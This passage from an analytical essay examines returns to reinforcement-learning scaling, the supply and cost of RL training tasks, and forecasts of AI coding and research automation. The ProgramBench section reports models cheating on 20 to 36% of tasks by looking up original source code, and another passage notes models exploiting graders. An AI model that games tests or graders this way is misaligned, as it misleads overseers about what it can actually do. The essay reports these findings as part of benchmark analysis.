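Epoch AI also holds that RL makes it possible to solve some tasks that no amount of inference could solve before, including many of METR's. But it agrees with Ord that RL does this largely by letting models work productively for longer, so users pay a high price for each new ability at first. It disagrees with him about how long the price stays high, and roughly estimates that it generally falls 5x to 10x a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight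 months, a rate of about 5x a year.

At those rates, a 30x increase in inference costs disappears in one and a half to two years. A system that needed half of an AI company's compute to do its coding would reach the Automated Coder's 5% limit in 12 to 17 months. Inference costs on this scale therefore delay automation but don't prevent it. However, Epoch AI has doubts about its own trend, because models below a certain size may never become good agents, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use. The falling prices also apply to abilities that already exist, and the first system to reach a new level may again need very long reasoning.

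### Ceilings in controlled experiments

Academic experiments can show where a run levels off, which OpenAI's charts cannot, but only at a much smaller scale. In the largest such study, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 they had held back. They fitted the S-shaped curve described earlier to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in their longest run, and it correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000 hours. Across three repeated runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points.

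They checked whether each change to the training method raised the ceiling, *A*, or only raised the efficiency exponent, *B*, so that the model approached the same ceiling with less compute. Keeping the chips busy while the model generated its attempts mostly improved efficiency. One loss function, the formula that turns rewards into adjustments to the model, had a higher ceiling than a common alternative. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind later. This is a reason for caution about Epoch AI's point on steeper slopes, since a steep curve may only be approaching its limit sooner. With *B* at about 2, the value for ScaleRL, the first tenfold increase in compute past the midpoint adds 49% of the total gain and the next adds 1%.

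The larger model had a higher ceiling and surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. When Khatri and colleagues let the small model write up to 32,000 tokens in each attempt instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but also had a higher ceiling. A ceiling on one set of problems therefore does not imply a limit on capability, but it does mean that more RL compute stops helping unless the laboratory also supplies larger models, longer attempts or harder problems, all of which add to the cost.

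It is uncertain how far larger models can keep raising the returns. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. The larger models consistently got more from the same compute and data, but the advantage began to level off as size increased. When data were scarce, performance depended mainly on the total amount of training data, and repeating problems did little harm, which eases the worry about running out of them.

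Ord's extrapolation assumes that straight lines continue. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well anyone can tell a straight line from an S-curve in advance. They trained one copy of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. Over the first 200 training steps, a straight line and an S-curve fitted the scores almost equally well. When they extended both runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other, which differed only in the added coding problems, leveled off. That extension covered about 0.3 of an order of magnitude of compute, while Ord's million-fold projection covers six orders of magnitude.

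The same experiments bear on his guess that RL adds depth without breadth. Cheng and colleagues gave one of Google's Gemma models the same mathematics training as the Qwen model. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. The training therefore transferred to other tasks, but improvement in mathematics did not predict which ones. Adding coding problems improved coding without producing a general gain. A forecaster cannot tell from these results whether RL on code will improve research taste.

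Some researchers think RL mainly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do occasionally, so pretraining would still limit what the model can do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes the main evidence for this view. An RL-trained model usually beats its pretrained version when each gets a few attempts per problem, but the pretrained version often catches up when each gets many. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics with 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a rarely solved task, they found that RL raised the share of problems a Qwen model solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

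Even a gain like that can come from RL amplifying an approach the model could already find. If a model finds the right approach once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding it within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the odds to one in 100, success within 1,024 attempts is nearly certain, though the model has learned no new approach. The difference between amplifying an old approach and learning a new one may matter less for a forecast than it seems, because an ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to a laboratory until RL makes it dependable.

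Pretraining also appears to affect how quickly models improve with RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this using chess, where they could control everything a model had seen. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, predicted its performance after a given amount of RL well. The slope of the RL curve also increased roughly in proportion to the number of pretraining tokens. If language models behave the same way, Ord's exchange rate is specific to the pretrained models behind o1 and o3, and better pretrained models would gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

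### Whether pretraining had stalled

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders a way to check Ord's premise. It disclosed how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict text that was not in their training data. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability, on average, to the token that actually comes next. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code.

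GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The score has fallen nearly twice as much since GPT-4 as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and OpenAI reports that the improvement accelerated steeply in 2026.

The timing supports Ord's description of the past but contradicts his expectation for the future. The blogger TheZvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, the larger model that OpenAI retired, was the exception in between and scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. This suggests that pretraining still responded to more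 compute in 2025, and that OpenAI had chosen to build its products on smaller models. Ord was right that pretraining had stalled in the models on sale, but that didn't mean it had stopped working.

The measurements have weaknesses. TheZvi reports that Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact, and that OpenAI has admitted the amount of test text is small. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens from a larger vocabulary than GPT-4 did, which may make each token harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch hides some real progress, but the fall from GPT-5.2 onward would remain as long as the later models divide text the same way. The scores come from a single company and measure how well models predict its code. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not improve these scores.

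The disclosure doesn't change Ord's calculation for RL compute, but it undermines the conclusion that inference is the only form of compute left to scale. Better pretraining may also have helped keep the Epoch Capabilities Index rising steadily in 2026, both directly and by giving RL a stronger model to start from.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably find a wave of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems quite suddenly once the company moved to the model that scored 0.76. But he acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. An AI system can work on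 a proof by reasoning alone, while a laboratory has to train models to test an idea about pretraining.

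## Mechanize's estimate of the training tasks that further scaling needs

Ord estimated how much models improve with more RL compute, but a laboratory can only use that compute if it has enough suitable training tasks. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how many it would need. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments, so it profits if laboratories decide they need many more. An environment is the setting in which a model attempts its tasks, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. Each task has a grader that scores the result.

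### The comparison with GPT-3

Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a language model on general text and then trained it again for each task. GPT-3 learned from so much text that it could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples, often better than models trained specifically for them. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the pre-GPT-3 stage, because laboratories train models in a few narrow environments and the resulting skills break down outside them. They expect training across thousands of diverse environments to produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks.

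A month earlier, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, the same three had attributed poor generalization to data rather than algorithms. They compared the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough compute. The comparison makes their prediction plausible but doesn't show how many environments a model would need to generalize broadly. People had also already written GPT-3's training text for other purposes, whereas someone has to build each environment.

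### From six years of tasks to ten thousand

Barnett and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1, which they said had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need 50,000 hours to do them all, or 5.7 years without a break. Erdil had estimated R1's RL compute at 6e23 FLOP. A run of 6e26 FLOP, comparable to a frontier pretraining budget, would use 1,000 times as much compute and need about 6,000 years of tasks. Barnett and colleagues rounded this to 10,000 years, claiming only that the order of magnitude was probably right.

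Mechanize compared the total to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V, each on the order of 10,000 years. If those are ordinary working years of 2,000 hours, the comparison understates the total, which is 10,000 years without a break, or about 44,000 working years.

The estimate depends on how much training a laboratory gets out of each task:

*T* = *C* / (*e* × *k* × *c*)

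*T* is the human task time needed, *C* is the total RL compute, *e* is the number of passes over the tasks, *k* is the number of attempts at each task per pass, and *c* is the compute that one attempt uses per year of human task time. Barnett and colleagues held *e* and *k* at R1's values, but had to rely on guesses for both. Erdil assumed 8,000 steps of 1,024 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem, which implies about 14 passes over 600,000 problems, or about 870 attempts per problem.

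DeepSeek's own account gives much lower numbers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, which amounted to 1.6 passes through the problem set. That implies about 208,000 problems and 26 attempts at each. The figure of 600,000 matches the number of reasoning samples DeepSeek collected for a later stage of supervised training.

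| Change to the estimate | Task time for 6e26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None (870 attempts per problem) | 6,000 years |
| Twice as many passes | 3,000 years |
| Four times as many attempts per pass | 1,500 years |
| Ten times the compute per attempt, as with a larger model | 600 years |
| 26 attempts per problem, as in R1-Zero | 200,000 years |

The last row may overstate the need, because laboratories pay for chip time even when the chips do little arithmetic. R1-Zero's problems represent about two years of human work, and during the training run its chips could have performed about 1.2e23 FLOP at pretraining efficiency. Scaling both up 5,000 times gives 6e26 FLOP and 10,000 years of human work. Measured in chip time, the requirement therefore matches the original estimate, because two errors in that estimate's inputs largely cancel.

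Repeated training on the same tasks cannot replace new tasks indefinitely. A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, and as it improves, more of its existing tasks become too easy to teach it anything. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted models to pass a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reached about 70%.

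### Rebuilding a program from its specification

Barnett and colleagues proposed getting thousands of years of tasks through replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software. For example, the model might receive a detailed specification of a command-line tool that encrypts files and write its own version. The grader then runs both programs on the same inputs to check that they behave identically. Laboratories could turn a vast amount of software on the internet into tasks this way.

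Rebuilding a 10,000-line encryption tool would train a model to read long instructions closely, follow them exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working on a task that might take a person a month. Barnett and colleagues chose these skills because AI systems often struggled with them. They conceded that engineers seldom have to copy a program exactly, although this happens when a company moves old software to a new system.

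The main difficulty is writing good tests. If the rebuilt tool fails on empty files and no test includes one, training rewards the faulty version. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work for 200 programs. An AI agent explored each original program, wrote tests, measured how much of the program's code the tests ran, and added more for the parts they missed. The tests ran 62% of the PHP interpreter's code, against 65% for the developers' own tests, and 86% of the code of Miller, a data tool, against 72%. Automatic tests can evidently be about as thorough as human ones, though both missed more than a third of PHP's code.

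Yang and colleagues built these tasks as a benchmark but note that the same process could produce training data. Laboratories would have to prevent cheating, however. When the researchers gave four models internet access, AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code.

None of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs, and its average cost was $3.81 per task. Models do better with more time and money. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark developed with METR, reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks.

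Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode overall, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Import AI (2026), say leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Models may remember some of the original code from pretraining, though Opus also rebuilt programs it showed no sign of having memorized. The improvement could have come from any part of training, so it is not evidence that replication training works. But models can now rebuild some programs that take weeks to write, so such programs are becoming usable as RL tasks.

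### What a task costs

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu shifted their emphasis from the number of tasks to their quality. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), they predicted that within about a year AI labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from tasks that programs generate in bulk.

Erdil and colleagues start from the compute spent on each task. They expected an attempt to average 500,000 tokens within a year. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would cost $2,400. Buying a poor task to save money would therefore waste much more on compute than it saved. The argument is sensible, but the total depends heavily on the number of attempts. They took 64 from R1, but DeepSeek reports 16, which would reduce the total to $600.

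Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices between $200 and $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Prices had therefore reached only the low end of the predicted range a few months before the prediction's deadline. The environments cost extra. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product like Slack.

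Mechanize's 10,000 years is about 88 million hours. If the average task took a person eight hours, a laboratory would need 11 million tasks, costing $2.2 billion to $22 billion at these prices. For comparison, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and projections put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $19 billion in 2026. If the average task took a month of working hours, the laboratory would need only around 500,000 tasks, costing about $1 billion at $2,000 each. A month-long task would probably cost more than that to make, and far more to train on. At gotree's price, 64 attempts at one task would cost $16,000.

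Longer tasks also help reconcile the two essays, since a laboratory could reach the same total task time with fewer, more expensive tasks. But supply depends on quality control as well as money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that keeping quality up was the hardest part of making more tasks, and that graders need many rounds of revision before models stop exploiting them. Suppliers have, however, begun to sell ready-made tasks, and Scale's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* offers environments for delivery within weeks rather than quarters.

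Some environments can generate their own tasks. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 of them, each a program that produces unlimited problems and checks the answers. In one, the model sorts lists of numbers, which get longer once it gets 90% right. Raising the difficulty this way prevented the stall that occurred when the model had mastered the hardest problems in a fixed set. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading AI models design the environments, but the results were too unreliable without human help, so they built all 400 by hand.

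### Whether more environments improve transfer

Zeng and colleagues also tested Mechanize's main claim on a small scale. They trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 environments that none had trained on. Scores rose with each increase in the number of training environments. A single environment can supply endless problems, so the gains must have come from the variety of environments, not the number of problems.

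They then took a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose original RL training had stopped producing gains and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training added only 0.49 points, even with over three times as much compute. Mechanize would predict this result, since gains that had nearly vanished on one set of problems returned on a broader one. The result also counts against the essayists' later doubts about generated tasks, at least for small models.

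*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on 20,000 generated problems from four coding environments improved the model's performance in mathematics more than training on 25,000 real problems from coding contests.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that RL in one domain, such as online shopping or box-pushing puzzles, made agents much better in that domain but often worse in others. This supports Mechanize's diagnosis, but it does not show that training in thousands of environments would solve the problem.

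All these experiments used short tasks with clear answers, and the models in the first two were far smaller than frontier models. The experiments show transfer from some checkable problems to others, but they don't show transfer to work that a program can't score.

Replication training may also lack the right kind of variety. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building environments with new rules, such as different available actions or consequences. Replication training mostly adds tasks under fixed rules, because the model always gets a specification and has to match a finished program. Ten thousand years of such tasks could make a model an excellent programmer without making it as broadly adaptable as the comparison with GPT-3 suggests.

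### The order this implies

A large supply of tasks would postpone falling returns but not the compute slowdown. At 6e26 FLOP, RL would already match a large pretraining budget. After that, the supply of tasks would have to grow about 4x a year, as fast as total training compute, unless laboratories used more compute on each task.

Barnett and colleagues gave no dates for automation, but their account implies that coding could be automated while RL was still producing good returns. They thought replication training could produce systems that complete very complex software projects on their own from precise specifications, which is close to an Automated Coder. They doubted that the same training would lead to full automation of labor, because the systems might still be poor at high-level management and at planning outside narrow software domains. They saw replication training as a step toward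 some later method, as pretraining had been toward RL.

Their earlier essay made a similar distinction within software engineering, which they thought might be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated. They expected AI to write most code soon, but it is hard to grade whether an engineer has understood a vague request or avoided a design decision that causes trouble years later. Erdil has separately argued that abundant research labor would not be enough without more compute.

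A Superhuman AI Researcher would therefore probably not arrive until someone finds the later method, and returns to RL could fall before then. Replication training works because the grader can compare the model's attempt with an existing, finished program. A researcher deciding which experiment to run next has nothing comparable to check the choice against.

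## The AI Futures Project's route through an automated coder

Mechanize gave no date for automated coding, but the AI Futures Project has published several since April 2025. It estimates what level of coding ability would amount to automated coding, then extrapolates a measured trend to find when AI will reach that level, allowing for AI that speeds up research along the way. RL matters to these forecasts mainly because it may explain why the trend has been so steep since 2024.

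### Extending METR's time horizon to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic built the first version for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading AI company develops a Superhuman Coder (SC) in early 2027. They started from the 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimated how far it would have to rise. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months on METR's tasks would be enough. Lifland thought an SC would need to handle six-month tasks in real work. He translated that into ten years on METR's tasks because the people who set METR's times were not the best in their fields. At 2,000 working hours a year, the horizon has to double 10 times to reach Jurkovic's figure and about 16 times to reach Lifland's.

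METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the faster estimate depended on few models. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. At that pace, models would meet Jurkovic's requirement after 45 months, at the end of 2028, and Lifland's in spring 2031.

They also gave a 40 to 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They argued that, for people at least, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. With that speedup, the ten doublings take 29 months and the sixteen take 37, so a requirement 80 times as long adds only eight months.

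Critics objected strongly to this shape. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the curve reaches any required horizon by the end of 2028, even if it starts from a fraction of a second. METR's data covered only 11 models, too few to settle whether the shape was right. Two curves can fit those points almost equally well even though one gives a horizon of a few months by 2030 and the other an infinite one.

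Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that the faster trend might come from agency training, meaning RL on tasks that take many steps, and they listed the trend as evidence for superexponential growth. METR had allowed for the opposite reading in its report, that agency training was a one-time boost and horizons would grow more slowly once developers had made the easy gains.

The model then shortened the time until an SC to account for AI speeding up research more and more as it approaches that level. In one example, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when an SC arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the part of the speedup above 1 to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code didn't subtract the 1 and gave 3.06 instead, which moved the median SC date about nine months too early. Running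 the faulty formula backward reveals the error, because it gives a speedup of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down at the time.

A second method handled transfer more directly. It started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks, and added time for everything the benchmark leaves out. One of the missing skills is working from a vague description with no tests to check the result. Lifland put this gap at 6 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic at 3, and professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch at about 18. They based the estimates on how much worse models do on RE-Bench when they can't make several attempts and keep the best-scoring one. This drop in performance is a reasonable proxy for losing feedback during a task, but it doesn't measure whether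 a model trained on scored tasks has learned to judge unscored work.

In April 2025, the time-horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. Their overall forecasts, which also considered factors outside the models, were later, at 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Lifland's time-horizon median moved to 2029 in May, after he revised the model in response to feedback.

### Coding, research taste and full automation

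In December 2025, the project replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which follows a leading AI company through three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and improving AI after both are automatic. The same equations apply throughout. Effective compute, *E*, measures how capable the best model is:

*E* = *C* × *S*

*C* is training compute and *S* is software efficiency. Research raises *S* at this rate:

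d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *T* × *X*

*T* is the company's research taste and *X* is its experiment throughput, roughly how much experimental work it gets done. The exponent *β* sets how much harder further improvements become. Dividing both sides by *S* shows that efficiency grows at a rate of *TX*/*S*^*β*, so a company has to keep increasing its research effort to hold the growth rate steady. METR, in its simpler version of the model, puts *β* between 0.3 and 1, which means that once efficiency has risen tenfold, the same growth rate takes between 2 and 10 times the research effort.

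Throughput combines experiment compute with coding labor:

*X* = [*α* *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*K* is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65 and *L* is coding labor raised to the power 0.5, because adding machines or coders in parallel brings diminishing returns. The median estimate for *ρ* is about −0.15, which makes compute and labor slight complements, so each is worth more when the company has more of the other. With equal weights (*α* = 0.5, chosen here for illustration), ten times the coding labor raises throughput 1.7x and ten times the experiment compute raises it 2x. The forecasters were very unsure how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research, with a 90% interval from 2x to about 200x. As discussed later, Ege Erdil argues that compute limits research more than forecasts like this one assume.

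In the coding stage, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks as effective compute rises. The share follows an S-curve that levels off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite level of effective compute. METR considers the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary. The original version of the model sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder (AC) by extrapolating METR's time horizon, with adjustments for slower growth in compute and labor, faster research and superexponential growth.

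The length of the taste stage depends on how good the AC's taste already is, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding helps while experiments still compete for compute. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is assumed to get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI taste rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and AI replaces the weakest researchers first. The project estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills. The model therefore assumes that gains on other tasks carry over to taste. If effective compute grew because AIs got better at checkable tasks, their modeled taste would rise at the estimated rate whether or not they had learned to choose better experiments.

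Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, cited newer, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste. The tasks were verifiable, so the results don't show whether the model would also match experts when no program can check the choice.

The taste stage leads to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), after which research no longer needs people. Progress then accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which it doesn't in the model's median case. In that case, if better taste were the only source of gains, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20% longer than the last, and the acceleration would fade without more compute. Successive doublings took less time in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. Automated research can therefore make up for flattening gains from RL for a while in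 most runs of the model, but it can do so indefinitely without growth in compute in only a minority.

### Why the superhuman coder moved five years

With Lifland's median parameters, the 2025 time-horizon model gave an SC in January 2027 if growth was superexponential. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the difference down as follows:

| Change | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
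| New parameter estimates, mostly for time-horizon growth | About 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before an SC | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and labor | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute as a separate input | About 1 year |

The two-year item has two parts. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, without getting harder to improve. The model also overestimated how much AI systems well short of an SC would speed up research, and the bug accounts for about half of that error.

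Only about 0.6 years of the total came from new data, which showed the 80% horizon rising more slowly than Lifland had expected. The rest came from changes in how the forecasters modeled research. The later date is not a sign that reinforcement learning had disappointed, because none of the four items reflects a new view of it.

The model's forecast remains extremely sensitive to the shape of time-horizon growth. METR reports that changing one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

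### Kokotajlo's argument that the RL boost would fade

When the model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo considered whether the faster trend since 2024 was the start of a superexponential curve, in which case horizons might soon shoot upward. He leaned against this for two reasons. Scores on other benchmarks had sped up too, and nobody had a theory for why those should be superexponential. AI companies had also begun scaling up RL rapidly in 2024, which was another plausible explanation for the faster trend. He argued that they could not keep doing so because they would "run into headwinds as RL becomes the majority of training compute".

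He therefore expected time horizon growth to slow toward its long-run average "starting about now", at the end of 2025, or whenever RL did become the majority. This is the compute slowdown Josh You had projected, with slower progress as its result. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that the slowdown would come within a year or two. He still considered it plausible, though unlikely, that the faster trend was the uptick the superexponential theory predicts shortly before horizons take off.

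The argument rests on timing, and other things also changed in 2024, so it can't show how much of the faster trend RL caused. The long-run average is also only a rough guide to the new pace. Horizons should grow somewhat faster than that average if pretraining compute keeps growing as it did before 2024, because RL would add further gains. Horizons could grow more slowly than the average if laboratories put most new compute into RL instead, because Ord estimates that RL gains less from each tenfold increase in compute than pretraining does.

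Kokotajlo nevertheless kept his median for an AC at late 2029, mainly because of the assumed shape of the curve, as a simplified calculation shows. If a model has an 80% horizon of one hour, that horizon would have to double about 12.6 times to reach three working years, which was Kokotajlo's requirement for an AC at the time.

| First doubling takes | Every doubling takes the same time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
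|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 5.5 months | 5.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 7 months | 7.3 years | 4.3 years |

The 10% figure comes from the 2025 model, and the calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research and any change in the growth of compute. A return from four-month to seven-month doublings delays the AC by about three years if doublings then stay the same length, but by less than two if they shorten. A seven-month trend with shortening doublings takes almost exactly as long to reach the AC as a four-month trend with doublings of constant length. Someone who believes in superexponential growth can therefore accept that the RL boost will fade and still expect an AC about as soon as someone who extends the RL-era trend.

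Kokotajlo tested this in the full model. With purely exponential growth and his other parameters unchanged, the AC came five years later, in 2034. When he also replaced his doubling time with the roughly four months typical of the RL era, the AC came in 2030. He was not sure the other parameters should stay fixed, because a forecaster who gives up superexponential growth should probably also change the horizon that counts as an AC.

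He had other grounds for expecting an AC this decade. He thought that scaled-up versions of current systems might automate all or nearly all of AI research if they were trained on far more, and more varied, RL environments, including some with much longer tasks, and that new methods would then follow quickly. He did not think developers would need human-like continual learning first, because a company might compensate by updating models often and building new environments quickly. This is close to Mechanize's proposal and would need the same enormous supply of good tasks.

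### How the model counts gains from RL

None of the equations above has a term for RL compute. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running automated coders, and the model counts RL and pretraining together as training compute.

This affects how the forecasting model accounts for gains from RL. As in Ord's example, a lab can raise RL compute tenfold from a small base while its total training compute barely grows. The resulting AI may be much better, and since *S* is effective compute divided by training compute, nearly all of the improvement counts as software efficiency, as if it came from better algorithms. Once RL is a large part of its total training compute, the lab can no longer get this kind of gain, and *S* grows more slowly even if the lab's researchers are as productive as before. The equations don't include this slowdown, so a forecaster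 who expects it has to add it by hand, for example by choosing a longer doubling time.

A slowdown in total compute would have a wider effect. *AI Futures Model* forecasts allow for one by projecting slower growth in compute, but *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simpler version in which the effect is easier to see. There, the rate of algorithmic progress depends only on the existing level of the algorithms, *A*, and the compute spent on research, *R*:

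d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *R*^*λ*

For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, *A*^*β* has to grow as fast as *R*^*λ*. If research compute starts growing half as fast, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too, so a compute slowdown slows growth in both parts of effective compute. The equation leaves out research labor, so it rules out by assumption that automated researchers could make up the difference. The AI Futures Model allows for this, and whether it is realistic depends on how useful research labor is when compute is scarce.

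The AI Futures Model doesn't represent training data separately. It implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thought data might hold progress back more than the model assumes, especially if developers couldn't rely fully on synthetic data, and guessed that modeling it would lengthen timelines "a bit". He moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to account for this and for unknown mistakes in the model, but didn't say how much of the delay came from data. For RL, the relevant data are tasks with reliable graders, and a serious shortage of these could cause returns to fall well before compute runs short.

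### METR's version without time horizons

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version with 8 parameters instead of 33. He thought that time horizon was too poorly defined to support the AI Futures Model's most important parameter, so he left it out. He also left out superexponential growth, complete automation and research taste as a separate skill. METR's note relates the automated share of research tasks, *f*, directly to effective compute:

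*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*E*/*E*half)^*v*

*E*half is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with capability. Kwa put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 times the effective compute if 1/*v* is 1.5, and 67 times if it is 4.2.

A rough calculation using the middle of Kwa's ranges comes close to his result. If *f* was 37.5% in January 2026 and 1/*v* is 2.85, reaching 99% takes about 2 million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumed that compute grew 2.6x a year and software efficiency 5x, so effective compute grew 13x a year. At that rate, automation reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. His simulations, in which compute growth slows after 2029 and automation speeds up research, give a median in 2032.

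Flattening would delay automation in the same calculation. If part of the fivefold software gain came from moving compute into RL, and software efficiency grew only 2x a year once that stopped, effective compute would grow 5.2x a year and 99% automation would arrive in late 2034, a substantial delay of about three years. The order would not change much, because automation would still arrive on the slower trend.

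Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or someone deliberately slowed it. He defined a wall as growth in compute and labor slowing around 2030, nobody finding a new architecture, and laboratories running out of new ways to use resources to improve performance. Laboratories had already scaled pretraining, RL from human feedback, RL for agency, and inference, and he thought one or two more such methods could keep progress going. In his view, then, falling returns to RL would stop automation only if nothing replaced RL. Finding a replacement is a modest requirement given the past few years, though Kwa's assumption of 5x software growth already includes the gains from recent changes of method. He could not test the model on earlier years because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

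### The faster trend of early 2026

The slowdown that Kokotajlo expected had not appeared by April 2026. Version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements showed a faster trend than the first version, and new models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up the pace seen since 2024. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new pace.

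| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's | Halstead's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

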